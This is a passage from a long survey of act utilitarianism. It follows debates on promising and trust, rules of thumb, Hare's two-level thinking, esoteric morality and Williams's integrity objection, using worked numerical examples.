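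Singer's argument also assumes more trust than Hodgson would grant. If the stranger ignores her answer, he has a 10% chance of boarding the bus to the hospital whatever she tells him. Telling the truth is better only if naming a bus makes him at least slightly more likely to board it.

Even a slight known tendency towards truth would break Hodgson's circle, though. In Lewis's example, suppose the receiver thinks there is a 51% chance that the message is true. Pressing the colour named is then worth 5.1 and pressing the other is worth 4.9, so he presses the colour named. If the sender can foresee this, he has a decisive reason to send a true message, and if the receiver can foresee that, he can be almost certain that the message is true. The circle therefore depends on a perfect balance between belief and disbelief. Singer thought that perfect act utilitarians would be at least a little more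 likely to tell the truth than to lie, but the lecturer asked why anyone should think so if the balance really is perfect.

Singer treated promises as a kind of truth-telling. When an act utilitarian says "I promise to come", she means that she now thinks coming will be best, that she expects to come, and that she knows the hearer will rely on her. The lecturer objected that this is closer to a forecast than a promise, because the hearer learns what she thinks best at the moment, and she may change her mind.

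### Mackie's simple games

J. L. Mackie worked through simple games in *The disutility of act-utilitarianism* (1973) and concluded that act utilitarians could co-operate and would come close to telling the truth. He agreed with Hodgson that promising would have only a limited role among them, but thought this did little harm because promises are normally meant to help people with different aims reach a compromise.

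Liberman recounts an example from David Hume. One farmer helps his neighbour with the harvest this week and hopes for help with his own next week. If both are selfish, the neighbour has no reason to return the favour, so they need a practice of promising, with some penalty for breaking one's word. Suppose a day's help gives the farmer who receives it a benefit of 10 units and the helper a burden of 2. An act utilitarian neighbour will help whether or not anyone helped her first, because helping does 8 units of net good. She has less need to promise because she already wants to help.

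Promises could still be useful for planning. Suppose she tells the farmer that she will come on Tuesday, and he cuts extra corn that will rot if she doesn't. Staying away would now waste 15 units as well as the 8 her help is worth, so she will stay away only for something worth more than 23. His reliance gives her more reason to keep her word, as the utilitarian account of promising predicts. He could rely on her because he already had a reason to expect her, since her help was worth more than the trouble of giving it.

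### Where the first expectation comes from

Adrian Piper thought most of these replies had missed the problem. *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation* (Piper 1978) argues that Singer's examples show only that truth-telling is useful in societies like ours, where people already expect the truth and plan around it. Hodgson had asked whether this expectation could arise among people who reason only as act utilitarians.

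Piper argued that Lewis and Allan Gibbard both assumed what they needed to explain. Gibbard's dissertation describes two act utilitarians who agree to play tennis, each of whom will go to the courts only if the other is likely enough to be there. According to Gibbard, they can draw on what they both know about whether people in their society have kept such agreements before. Piper answered that this history is what needs explaining. Piper also objected to Lewis's assumption that the people in the two rooms tell the truth whenever doing so is useful, because it presupposes that telling the truth can already be useful.

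Gibbard also explained how a history of kept agreements might begin. People who had just openly converted to act utilitarianism would sometimes keep an agreement in order to teach others what to expect from them. Hodgson had denied that this could work, because he thought that if an act was best for other reasons, doing it gives no evidence that the person will do things because she promised to. Piper defended a version of Hodgson's answer, arguing that a kept promise has its special value only if it satisfies an expectation, and that nobody could have expected anyone to keep the first promise.

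That does not hold for every promise. In the harvest example, the farmer expects his neighbour to come because her help is valuable, and by relying on her he gives her a further reason to come. If she comes, he learns that she takes his reliance into account, and he can rely on her a little more next time. Piper's answer works better for actions that have no value until somebody expects them, such as turning up on Tuesday when Wednesday would have been just as good. In these cases people need a precedent, or an obvious feature that draws them to the same choice.

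Piper also denied that the players have only two options. If neither tennis player can predict the other at all, either might go to the courts, stay at home, walk the dog or do a headstand. With so many possibilities, they would not see a chance meeting at the courts as solving anything, so it would set no precedent.

Piper's later book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, considers a simpler suggestion, which Piper credits to Rawls. Act utilitarians would remember the rules of thumb they followed before their conversion, including those about truth and promises, and could go on using them. Piper objects that an express agreement to keep the old rules would need a working practice of agreement. Piper also objects that the rules had proved their worth among people who were not all act utilitarians, so their success is no evidence that they would work in a society of act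 utilitarians.

Requiring act utilitarians to start from nothing makes the problem harder than it would be in any actual society. People who converted tomorrow would still speak the same language, remember who had been reliable, and know that their neighbours remembered it too. An act utilitarian is supposed to use all the evidence she has about other people. Evidence from before the conversion may be weaker afterwards, but it is unlikely to be worthless, and Singer's reasoning needs only a slight tendency to begin with. The requirement would also cause trouble for other moral theories, since someone who follows the rule "tell the truth" can't tell anyone anything until people share expectations about what words mean.

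Liberman thinks the critics seriously weakened Hodgson's argument and that useful conventions can break the circle. But conventions don't remove the older difficulty. A convention lets Ben know what to expect of Anna, but if breaking her word would do slightly more good, act utilitarianism still requires her to break it.

Singer's own remaining reply was that keeping a promise helps preserve a useful practice. Hodgson had argued earlier that people who built up such a practice would be forming habits of doing things that act utilitarianism sometimes forbids, and so would already have partly rejected it. The MIT lecturer added that one breach does so little damage to the practice that even a small gain could outweigh it.

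### One act utilitarian among other people

Hodgson argued separately that a lone act utilitarian would sometimes fail to produce good results that would have been possible if he had not been an act utilitarian. Sumner (1969), in *Consequences of Utilitarianism*, a review that shares its title with Hodgson's book, sets out the conditions. Smith accepts act utilitarianism, always tries to act on it and applies it correctly. Nobody else accepts it, but the others know what Smith believes, understand its implications and do not criticise him for acting on it. Smith knows all this.

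This argument doesn't need a circle of expectations. Suppose Ben knows that Anna breaks her word whenever she can gain 10 units and the chance of discovery is below 20%. He won't trust her with anything she could betray in secret, so she loses chances to do good that a more rigid person would have. The condition that nobody criticises Smith also matters, because blame for broken promises would be another bad consequence for him to count and would make him more reliable.

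Mackie denied that such a person's efforts must defeat themselves. Smith could also see the problem and try to become more rigid, or he could keep his beliefs private, as Sidgwick had suggested. Piper thought that act utilitarians would be driven to secrecy even among close friends. If Smith advises a friend to do something, the friend has to wonder whether Smith thinks it best or is recommending it only to get him to do something else. This suspicion does harm, but the harm is limited. The easiest way to get a friend to do something is usually to recommend it, and a friend who knows Smith well can allow for the exceptions.

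### Harmful to accept, or false

If Hodgson was right that a society of act utilitarians would lose the benefits of promising and truth-telling, then general acceptance of act utilitarianism would do harm. As the MIT lecturer pointed out, it would not obviously follow that the theory is false. It might be true even if people should not believe it, or should not always live by it. Similarly, a patient's belief that he is dying can make him worse and still be true.

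An argument that act utilitarianism is false because accepting it would do harm needs a further premise. One that would suffice is that the true moral theory is the one whose general acceptance would do the most good. But an act utilitarian has no reason to grant this, since it already contains the central idea of rule utilitarianism.

Piper relied on a different premise, that people must be able to acknowledge moral principles openly to one another. Piper doubted that anyone could regard a principle as correct if only the person who held it could ever acknowledge it. Someone can accept this premise without being a utilitarian. Whether an act utilitarian should accept it depends partly on whether people discover morality or invent it, a question Regan raised and left open. If people invented morality in order to live together, a principle they had to hide from one another would be a failure,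 but if there are moral facts to discover, they might not be safe to publish.

A third premise is that a true theory cannot defeat its own aims when everyone successfully follows it. Successfully following a theory differs from accepting it and trying to follow it, and Regan thought that the results of success matter more when choosing between theories. On this test Hodgson's argument fails, because in a society where people tell the truth and believe one another, each true statement may well be the best act available, so everyone can satisfy act utilitarianism and still enjoy the benefits of trust. Sachs (2004) explains that the philosopher Derek Parfit brought the charge of self-defeat against moral theories that give different people different aims, such as each parent's aim of helping her own children. Act consequentialism gives everyone the same aims.

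### Harsanyi on assurance and incentives

John Harsanyi left expectation and incentive effects out of his voting examples, but in work published in 1977 and 1982 he treated them as the main advantage of rules. He argued that an act utilitarian breaks a promise whenever doing so produces slightly more good, so people who knew this would be less sure of the future and less willing to do useful work now in return for a promised reward. He did not claim that promising would be impossible among act utilitarians.

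As in the voting case, Harsanyi's rule utilitarian chooses one strategy for all rule utilitarians. She also assumes that everybody knows the chosen rules, since anyone can in principle work out which rules are best. So when she considers an exception to keeping promises, she has to ask what people would do if they knew in advance that promises of this kind might not be kept.

Suppose that 100 pairs of people could each make a bargain worth 20 units of good. In 30 cases, breaking the promise will turn out to do 1 unit more good than keeping it. In one other case, an emergency will mean that breaking the promise does 50 units more good. Suppose also that half the people refuse to bargain if they know that nearly a third of promises will be broken.

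| Rule that everyone knows | Bargains made | Value of bargains | Gain from broken promises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never break a promise | 100 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Break one only in an emergency | 100 | 2,000 | 50 | 2,050 |
| Break one whenever it does more good | 50 | 1,000 | 40 | 1,040 |

If trust stayed the same, the last rule would be the best, with a total of 2,080. But it loses to the emergency rule if even two people in every hundred stop making bargains. Harsanyi's argument therefore requires people only to notice and react a little. Psychologists have since tried to measure how much they do react. His test also explains why the best rule makes an exception for the emergency but not for the 30 minor gains, since only the emergency is worth the small loss of assurance.

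An act utilitarian can agree with every figure in the table. If she were drafting a law of contract, she would choose the emergency rule, because passing a law is an act and its effects include what people come to expect. She would support penalties for breaking promises and raise her children to keep their promises. She could also point out that the loss of bargains depends on people being self-interested. In a society where everyone cared only about the total, someone would do useful work whether or not he expected a reward, though he would still need to know what others were going to do.

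The disagreement is about someone who has already made her bargain and could break it for one of the 30 small gains without anyone finding out. Harsanyi acknowledged that a single breach normally reduces trust very little, but he thought a rule utilitarian should also count what follows logically from a rule that permits such breaches. An act utilitarian replies that her secret breach changes nobody's expectations, and that the other 29 breaches are not effects of hers.

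Harsanyi chose between the theories by asking which would make society better off. Hodgson's argument lacked the premise that this test identifies the correct theory, and an act utilitarian can reject that premise here too. She can hold that the test settles which rules people should teach and enforce, but that an act is still right or wrong according to its own consequences.

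## The standard of right action and the method of deciding, 1971–2019

An act utilitarian can teach her children to keep their promises and still say that a secret breach was right, because she distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. The American philosopher R. Eugene Bales gave this distinction its best-known statement in a 1971 article whose title asks whether act utilitarianism is an account of right-making characteristics or a decision-making procedure. Critics had objected that people cannot apply the theory to real choices, or that they run into paradoxes when they try. Bales answered that these arguments fail because they confuse the criterion with the procedure.

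This answers the complaint that consequences are difficult to calculate, but not the objection that framing an innocent man would be wrong even if the sheriff had calculated them correctly. Act utilitarians must still explain how people should decide, if not by calculating.

### Why not calculate each time

Four of Hooker's five reasons against constant calculation can apply to a single decision. Suppose a doctor has promised a patient not to tell his wife that he is seriously ill, and wonders whether telling her would do more good. The doctor doesn't know how the wife would react, or whether the patient would stop coming for treatment. The doctor could find out only by questioning people who know the couple, which would take time and might give the secret away. The doctor is embarrassed at evading the wife, and so is likely to overrate the good that telling her would do. And if patients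 knew that doctors weighed each secret in this way, some would stop confiding in them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the last of these four, the loss of trust, is more controversial than the others because Lewis and Singer denied that trust would break down among act utilitarians. But they were answering Hodgson, who imagined act utilitarians who never made mistakes. Patients who know that doctors are as biased as anyone else have a more ordinary reason for distrust.

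Under act utilitarianism, each person should use whatever way of deciding would do the most good if she adopted it. A careful doctor should therefore have more freedom to make exceptions to rules than a careless one. Rule consequentialists usually look instead for the rules that would be best for a whole society to accept. In practice the two approaches differ little, since act consequentialists mostly ignore differences between people and recommend the same familiar rules to everyone.

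### Rules of thumb and the gas bill

Smart gave rules a modest part in deciding how to act. He thought that people would go mad if they worked out the consequences of every trivial promise, so a utilitarian trains himself to keep promises in normal circumstances. Similarly, he thought a man who sees that his wife is tired should offer to wash the dishes without first comparing the consequences of his options, because such comparisons would make married life a misery. But Smart also held that people who act from habit are not choosing, and that they should apply the utilitarian test when they do stop to choose. His act utilitarianism was therefore partly a decision procedure, although Bales had argued that act utilitarianism need not be one.

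In "The indirect pursuit of utility", a chapter of his book with Smart, Bernard Williams agreed that rules of thumb make sense on what he called the "gas bill" model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gas company spends 30p sending out a 5p bill and so loses 25p. Paying a clerk to find and stop the bill would cost £1, so the company does better to let it go. But if a clerk has already found the bill and seen the mistake, letting it go saves nothing. Similarly, a rule of thumb saves a person the trouble of investigating, but once she has investigated and found an exception, she has no reason to follow the rule.

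Someone who uses rules in this way knows that she will sometimes do the wrong thing, because she can't identify every exception without investigating every case. To limit her mistakes, she has to watch for signs that a case is unusual. Williams thought Smart was therefore entitled to much less spontaneity than he wanted. The husband at the sink cannot both act from simple affection and watch for reasons to leave the dishes.

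### Whether the standard has a job

Williams's main argument was that Smart could not have a standard of right action that stayed out of people's deliberations. He began by asking how act utilitarians differ from people who judge acts by rules or by traits of character. The two sides can agree about how much good a rule does, since an act utilitarian can count all the acts that people do because the rule exists. They disagree only about which acts are right.

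Williams then asked what use a utilitarian could make of knowing that an act was right. It doesn't settle whether to praise the act, because for Smart that depends on the effects of the praise. Nor do utilitarians see much point in reproaching themselves over the past. The remaining use is in deciding what to do. The answer "whatever will have the best consequences" helps a person decide only if it means that she should ask which act will have the best consequences. Williams concluded that act utilitarianism must be a theory about how to decide, or it has no distinctive place.

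One reply is that people need the standard of right action to choose their habits and rules. This misses Williams's point, because rule utilitarians also choose rules by their results. To pick the best habit of promise-keeping, a person has to know how much good each habit would do, which she can work out without deciding which individual acts are right.

A better reply is that the standard does guide people when they know they have found an exception. Act and rule utilitarians disagree about what the clerk with the bill in his hand should do, and about what Smart's man back from the desert island should do. The standard therefore has a practical use, though a small one. This reply doesn't help act utilitarians who want people to be so attached to a rule that they would keep it even in these cases.

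Someone who believes in moral facts can also deny that the standard of right action needs a practical use, just as the laws of physics determine where a golf ball goes whether or not any golfer uses them. Smart could not easily say this, because he thought that ultimate moral principles express people's attitudes. It is hard to see what attitude a principle would express if it ought to influence neither what people do nor what they praise. Williams aimed his argument at Smart and acknowledged that utilitarians with a different view of moral truth might answer differently.

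Williams also thought that once utilitarians begin to recommend other ways of thinking, they have no natural place to stop. His most serious example is conflict. A utilitarian does the least bad thing that will prevent the worst outcome, which can mean striking first. An opponent who knows this will escalate, and the utilitarian cannot back down without unjustifiably risking other people's well-being. People brought up to hold back, even when that has some bad effects, have a better chance of containing the quarrel. Utilitarians therefore have a reason to bring people up not to think as utilitarians.

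In a more fanciful example, an enlightened government keeps a colony of people with Old Testament morals and secretly televises their lives to remind its own citizens how much misery utilitarianism spares them. If the scheme works, many of the colonists' acts are right by the utilitarian standard, even though the scheme depends on viewers thinking them wrong. Williams thought the world would probably contain the most well-being if few people, or none, accepted utilitarianism. He left open whether this would show that the theory is unacceptable or only that no one ought to accept it.

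### Hare's archangel and prole

R. M. Hare wanted people to hold moral rules more firmly than Smart did, but he also wanted act utilitarian thinking to have a regular role. He set out his solution in a 1976 essay and, most fully, in *Moral Thinking* (1981). *Moral Conflicts* (Hare 1978) explains it with an example. Hare has promised his children a picnic on the river at Oxford when a lifelong friend arrives from Australia for one afternoon and wants to see the colleges. He feels that he ought to do both. His principles about promises and friendship conflict, so they can't settle the matter, and he needs another kind of thinking.

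| | Intuitive thinking | Critical thinking |
|---|---|---|
| What people use | Simple, general principles learned through upbringing and experience | The full facts of the case, with principles as detailed as the case requires |
| When it suits them | Everyday life, especially under stress or temptation | When principles conflict, or when they have leisure to choose which principles to teach |
| Who would need or use nothing else | The "prole" | The "archangel" |

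Hare's archangel has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, and can see at once what is best in any situation. The prole, named after the lower class in George Orwell's *1984*, cannot think critically even when there is time. Everybody is partly one and partly the other. Hare thought that philosophers could not determine when a person should think like the archangel and when like the prole, because that depends on how far she can trust herself.

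Hare argued that critical thinking must reach the same judgements as act utilitarianism. Anyone who makes a moral judgement about a situation must accept it for every situation exactly like it, including those in which she is in someone else's position and has that person's preferences. Hare thought she could then accept only a judgement that does the best, on balance, for everyone involved. Critical thinkers would use the same method to choose the simple principles that people should learn. So on Hare's account act utilitarianism belongs at the critical level, and something like rule utilitarianism, with fairly general rules, at the intuitive level.

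These rules differ from rules of thumb because Hare wanted people to feel guilty when they break a moral principle, even rightly. Gunners and navigators feel no guilt when they drop a short cut. Hare imagined crossing from East to West Berlin with a young woman hidden in his luggage, because the police would mistreat her if they caught her. He is certain that he should lie to the guards, but he feels guilty when he does and thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt.

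The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains the choice of simple principles by comparing the good that comes from acting on a principle with the good that comes from accepting it. A principle that permitted adultery when a marriage was breaking up anyway might do more good than a flat prohibition, if people applied it correctly. But people who are good at making excuses would apply the exception too often, so the prohibition might be better to teach. A person who has learned it may be unable to break it even in the rare case where she should. Hare accepted this drawback because teaching people to allow for such cases would lead to more mistakes in ordinary ones.

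### Cases that never happen

Hare used the two levels to answer the framing case. Critics stipulate that the sheriff knows nobody will ever discover the man's innocence, and then point to our horror at the hanging. Hare replied that a utilitarian should expect this horror. Parents rightly bring up children to feel it at the killing of innocent people, because the feeling leads them to act well in the cases they will actually meet. They will feel it in the invented case too, whatever the right answer is, so Hare concluded that it is no evidence against utilitarianism.

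He compared this to a rule about seat belts. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it is rational always to wear one. Someone who rejects the rule because a belt might trap an unconscious driver in a burning car is giving too much weight to a rare case. Hare said the size of the effects matters as well as their probability. Suppose the belt prevents 10 units of harm in each of 95 collisions, or 950 in all. If it caused an extra 10 units in each of the other five, the rule would still be excellent. If it caused an extra 200 in each, the loss would be 1,000 and the rule would be bad. So people who choose principles to teach can ignore a rare case only if its stakes are not too high.

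The reply removes some evidence against utilitarianism but supplies none in its favour. If people would be horrified whether or not the hanging was wrong, their horror doesn't show whether it was. Hare thought that his argument from the logic of moral judgements provided the positive case for utilitarianism. Smart could not use the reply so freely, because he had appealed to his readers' benevolence, which is also partly a product of upbringing.

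The reply also covers fewer cases than it seems to. The sheriff's certainty is far-fetched, but officials do sometimes frame people, and some think it very unlikely that the truth will come out. Hare could say that such officials usually underestimate the risk and overestimate the benefit. This is a good reason never to trust them with the decision, but it doesn't show that an archangel would always disagree with them.

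Hare admitted that some of the standard counterexamples are realistic. In one, a man like Brandt's Frenchman uses electricity during a power crisis against the government's instructions. Hare said he would not be willing to let others do this to him while he went without, even if he never found out. He concluded that secret cheating harms the people who are cheated, because it frustrates their strong desire not to be taken advantage of.

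The earlier heating figures show how much this can matter. When 99 of the 100 households obey, the one that overheats gains 10 units of comfort and does 1 unit of damage. If being cheated bothers each of the other 99 by even a tenth of a unit, they lose 9.9 units between them. The total is 10 − 1 − 9.9, or −0.9, so the overheating is wrong.

This saves the ordinary verdict, but only for a utilitarian who thinks that people can lose well-being without feeling it, which Bentham could not have accepted. It also works only if the neighbours mind. And if desires count even when their frustration never affects the person who has them, it is hard to exclude a neighbour's desire about what other people eat or whom they sleep with. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Hare reports that he left open which preferences to count, though he was inclined to count them all.

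### Living on two levels

Williams and Mackie doubted that one person could think in both of Hare's ways. To resist temptation, she has to regard lying as wrong in itself, but at the critical level she knows that her aversion to lying is a device for satisfying as many preferences as possible. Hare replied that a commander in battle can think about tactics, victory and the principles he learned in training all at once.

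The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article objects that this comparison suits rules of thumb, which a commander drops when they stop serving victory, whereas Hare wanted principles that people feel guilty about breaking. That seems right about commanders, but Hare's Berlin example shows that people can feel guilty about breaking a principle even when they judge that they should. Someone can know why her parents taught her not to lie, judge that she should lie now, and still feel bad about it. It is more doubtful that her guilt would stay as strong for decades if she regularly reminded herself that it was only useful.

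In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, the economist Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams (1982) asked where critical and intuitive thinking were supposed to take place, and found two answers in Hare's essay. One person may think critically in quiet moments and intuitively the rest of the time, or some people may think critically while the others live by the principles. They called the social form of the second arrangement "Government House utilitarianism", in which a utilitarian elite controls a society whose majority may not share its beliefs.

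### Secrecy

Sidgwick had accepted something similar a century earlier. In a passage quoted in Pomona College course notes, he concluded that secrecy may make an otherwise wrong act right, and that utilitarians should keep this opinion itself "comparatively secret". He added that a utilitarian might reasonably want most people to reject some utilitarian conclusions, or even to avoid utilitarianism altogether, because its calculations are too complex and uncertain to be safe in their hands.

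Anna's promise illustrates his reasoning. With a 10% chance of discovery, she can expect to do 5 units more good by breaking it. If she also recommends this policy in public, and ten of her listeners trust promises a little less as a result, with 1 unit of harm each, her advice does 10 units of harm, twice the expected gain from breaking the promise. So she should break the promise but not recommend doing so. For the same reason, she should not announce that some good policies are best kept quiet, since her listeners could easily guess what she meant.

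Williams found the same lack of openness in Smart's view of blame. Blame works largely because people think they deserve it, and it tends to fail when they think it unfair. If they learned that their critics asked only whether blame would be effective, it would lose some of its effect, so the practice depends on most people not knowing this. Williams thought Smart's theory also made self-reproach difficult, because someone who believes the theory knows he is blaming himself only for the effect.

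Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, defines an esoteric theory as one that, if true, gives some people sufficient reason not to embrace it, where embracing a theory means both believing it and relying on it in deliberation. By this definition, act utilitarianism is esoteric if it gives even one person sufficient reason not to deliberate with it. This can happen without any secrecy, as with a doctor who believes the theory, tells everyone so and keeps confidences by habit. The objection that a theory is esoteric is much more serious when the theory requires some people to keep others from believing it.

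Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), defended Sidgwick on the more serious version too. They argued that consequentialism seems to imply that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend. They thought admitting this helps explain why people can accept consequentialism and still disapprove of some of its implications. Disapproval of secret exceptions does good, since most people who make them are dishonest or mistaken. This is much like Hare's answer to the framing case and has the same limit, because it explains the disapproval without showing that the secret act is right.

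One of their targets was Hooker, whose rule consequentialism requires moral rules to be suitable for public acknowledgement. His reply, *Publicity in morality* (Hooker 2010), spelled out what this involves. It must be possible for the rules to be widely known, taught to children, and used by people to guide their own conduct and their reactions to others, and to justify their behaviour to one another. He traced the idea through Rawls and Kurt Baier back to Kant. The rule "Break a promise when nobody will find out" fails this test because, if it were generally known, people would have less trust in every promise made without witnesses.

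An act utilitarian can agree that this is a bad rule to teach and still deny that Anna acted wrongly. Piper's premise that people must be able to acknowledge moral principles openly would rule this answer out, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer reject that premise. Those who think the purpose of morality is to let people justify themselves to one another will side with Hooker, while those who think it is to make lives go well have less reason to.

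The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, suspects Singer of telling a "noble lie" by asking the public to do less for others than his theory implies, so as not to put them off. Whether or not the suspicion is fair, readers who know that an author has defended useful concealment in print have some reason to discount that author's advice. A utilitarian should count that loss of trust, which gives even a believer in esoteric morality a reason to practise very little of it.

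### Two arguments for one standard

Even if act utilitarianism is only a criterion of rightness, its defenders still have to argue that the criterion is correct. In *Consequentialism and Respect*, Eggleston (2019) distinguishes two main strategies, each represented by an imaginary philosopher, and shows that they expose the theory to different objections.

The Consequentialist begins with the value of states of affairs. On this view, only well-being makes a state of affairs better, its value depends on total well-being, and an act is right if no alternative has better consequences. Act utilitarianism follows. The Respecter begins with conflicts between individuals, which she wants to settle in a way that treats everyone with respect. She thinks respecting people means aiming to protect and promote their interests, which consist in their well-being. She adds up the gains and losses, giving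 nobody's extra weight, and chooses the largest net gain. This also gives the largest total, so she too arrives at act utilitarianism. Eggleston finds traces of her strategy in Hare, who described his own route to utilitarianism as Kantian.

Critics often complain that act utilitarians treat people as mere receptacles of well-being, valuable only for what they contain. This is a serious problem for the Consequentialist, who helps individuals as a means to increasing total well-being. He can answer that it is better to be treated as a receptacle than as a statue, but this doesn't show that he cares about people for their own sakes. The Respecter can say that she does, because she started with individuals and only later found that her principles maximise the total.

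The Respecter's difficulty is her account of respect. In one of Eggleston's examples, Andy and Bonnie want the same promotion. Bonnie has more seniority and ability, but Andy would benefit much more because he is the only earner in a large family. The Respecter has to hold that respecting them both means giving Andy's claim more weight, though most people would think respect also involves what Bonnie deserves. The Consequentialist may have to favour Andy too, but he doesn't have to call this a way of respecting Bonnie.

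The Consequentialist can also appeal to prudence. People generally think it rational to promote their own good as far as they can, which gives some reason to expect the same of morality. This argument does not help the Respecter, whose reasoning never appeals to the principle that right acts have the best consequences. But she can accept act utilitarianism while denying that she is a consequentialist. She may even believe that preserving nature makes the world better in itself, while holding that only effects on well-being make acts right or wrong.

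Eggleston does not discuss secrecy, which is a problem for both characters because they accept the same standard and so have the same reasons to hide it. It may be a bigger problem for the Respecter, since by her definition an official who deceives people for their own benefit is treating them with respect.

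## Motives and character, 1973–2026

Smart and Hare asked which rules and habits a utilitarian should bring to a decision. People also bring loves, loyalties and causes, which they seldom value for their overall good effects. In his book with Smart, Williams argued that act utilitarianism cannot make sense of such commitments, basing his argument on two invented cases.

### George and Jim

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find a job, and the strain of living on his wife's earnings is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. If he refuses, the post will go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously, which is partly why the older chemist wants George to have it.

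Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, wanders into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, picked at random, as a warning against protest. The captain offers Jim the guest's privilege of shooting one villager himself, after which the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The villagers beg him to accept.

Act utilitarianism implies that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams thought the theory was wrong about George and probably right about Jim. In both cases he objected to how easily it reaches its answer, since it leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves.

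### Distress and precedent

Utilitarians often reach a more comfortable verdict by counting an act's remoter effects, and Williams examined two of them. One is the agent's own distress. Jim might have nightmares for years, but one man's nightmares weigh little against nineteen lives. George's misery would be a larger share of what is at stake. Williams argued, however, that a strict utilitarian should give it no weight, because if taking the job is best apart from George's distress, that distress comes from a false belief that he has done wrong.

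Classical utilitarians answer that pain counts however confused its cause. Williams replied with a case of prejudice. In a version with invented figures, 10,000 citizens each lose 1 unit of well-being because they hate living near a harmless minority of 100 people, each of whom would lose 50 units if expelled. If every pain counts, a utilitarian should favor expulsion, which prevents a loss of 10,000 units and causes a loss of 5,000. Utilitarians can avoid this result by ignoring feelings that rest on irrational views, but then they must ignore George's distress too.

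The other effect is the precedent an act sets for other people. If shooting is best for anyone in Jim's position, then anyone who copies him in that position also does what is best. His example does harm only if people copy it in different situations. Williams accepted that people do make this mistake, so the effect is real and utilitarians should count it. But hardly anyone will ever be in a position like Jim's, and George's choice of job is not public enough to influence many people. Williams also noticed that utilitarians tend to accept flimsy evidence of such effects when those effects support the respectable answer.

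### Integrity

Under act utilitarianism, the twenty deaths count against Jim's refusal, because they would not all have happened otherwise. Williams agreed that Jim would be responsible for them in some sense, but denied that Jim would have made Pedro shoot. On the utilitarian view, Pedro's and the captain's own projects determine what Jim has to do.

Williams was concerned with commitments, the projects around which people build their lives, such as a cause, a career or devotion to another person. He did not object to giving up a holiday plan when other people's needs outweigh it. Utilitarians need people to have commitments, because people cannot be happy by pursuing nothing but happiness. Yet utilitarianism requires George to treat his opposition to these weapons as one satisfaction among others, and to drop it when other people's projects turn the sum against it. Williams called this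 an attack on his integrity in the most literal sense, because it cuts him off from the convictions that his actions come from. Counting the pain of giving up the commitment doesn't help, because someone who can regard his deepest conviction as a source of pleasure and pain has already stopped treating it as a conviction.

A critic may say that George is self-indulgent, keeping his hands clean while someone else does worse. Williams considered this charge in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. The charge fits a man who thinks mainly about his own virtue, but George may refuse simply because he hates the weapons.

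The integrity objection would be too strong if it protected every deep commitment. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, noted that women's demands for equality disrupted projects that mattered greatly to many men. He thought it unduly conservative to favour people whose lives suit the present order over those who would live better after a change. He also argued that people need to examine their deepest commitments to control their own lives, since they often acquired them young from their family or class. Williams could accept much of this, because he denied that the sum of satisfactions could settle the matter by itself but did not claim that commitments always prevail. Venkatesh, in a doctoral thesis defending utilitarianism against the objection, observes that readers have disagreed about what exactly it is.

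### A day at Chartres

Utilitarians can also ask which commitments and desires do the most good. In *Motive Utilitarianism* (Adams 1976), the American philosopher Robert Adams set out the view that one pattern of motives is morally better than another to the extent that it has more utility. This view evaluates only motives, so it does not imply that an act is right if it comes from the best motives.

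In Adams's example, an art lover called Jack visits Chartres cathedral for the first time. He had planned to spend the morning there but stays all day, because he wants to see everything. He will miss his dinner, drive for hours in the dark, which he hates, and struggle to find a bed. Late in the day he is looking at some carvings on the choir screen that he doesn't much enjoy and won't remember well. He knows that he would be happier on balance if he left, but he stays. By act utilitarian standards this is wrong. Yet if he had cared more about maximising well-being than about seeing everything, he would probably have enjoyed the whole day much less. With invented figures:

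| What Jack cares about most | Enjoyment | Cost of staying too long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing everything in the cathedral | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Maximising well-being | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The motive in the top row is better, although it leads Jack to waste 20 units. It would be better still to enjoy the day fully and leave on time, for a total of 100, but Adams thought that a strong concern to maximize utility tends to spoil enjoyment. The 100 units can't justify the time at the choir screen, because Jack would still have enjoyed the rest of the day if he had walked past the carvings.

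An act utilitarian might reply that motive utilitarianism follows from his own theory, which already tells people to cultivate useful motives. Adams answered with the example of two women, Martha and Mary. Martha, an overscrupulous utilitarian, always does the best act open to her. This includes trying many times to become absorbed in particular things, because she and her friends would be happier if she were, but she always fails. Mary has always had such interests without trying. Adams thought that a motive utilitarian has some reason to say Martha has lived less well, although act utilitarianism finds no fault in anything she has done. He argued that people ask whether they have lived well, as well as what they should do.

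Adams saw a difficulty in holding both act and motive utilitarianism. If the best motives leave people indifferent to small losses of utility, act utilitarianism gives them duties that it would be harmful to take seriously, and these hardly seem to be moral duties. He suggested replacing act utilitarianism with "conscience utilitarianism", on which people have a duty to do an act if and only if the most useful kind of conscience would demand it. On this theory, Jack does nothing wrong, but a person who steals a trinket from a shop does, even if the theft does very little harm. Adams left open whether the most useful conscience would also forbid some acts of stealing or lying that maximise utility. If it would, the theory would roughly agree with rule utilitarianism in practice.

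### Juan and Linda

Jack risks only some comfort, but Railton, another American philosopher, applied similar reasoning to marriage. In his example, a husband named John takes excellent care of his wife, Anne. John explains that people should help when they are specially well placed to, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else. Railton thought Anne might be hurt to hear this, since John's explanation seems to leave her out.

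Railton gives the example of Juan, who is devoted to his wife, Linda, and says he does things for her because he loves her. He defends this only when a friend presses him about needier people, saying that the world is better when people can have relationships like his and Linda's, and that those who try to save the world by themselves burn out. Railton called someone like Juan a sophisticated consequentialist, who is committed to leading a life that does the most good but not to any particular way of making decisions. Juan acts for Linda's sake, but he would look for a different sort of life if he came to think this one was morally indefensible.

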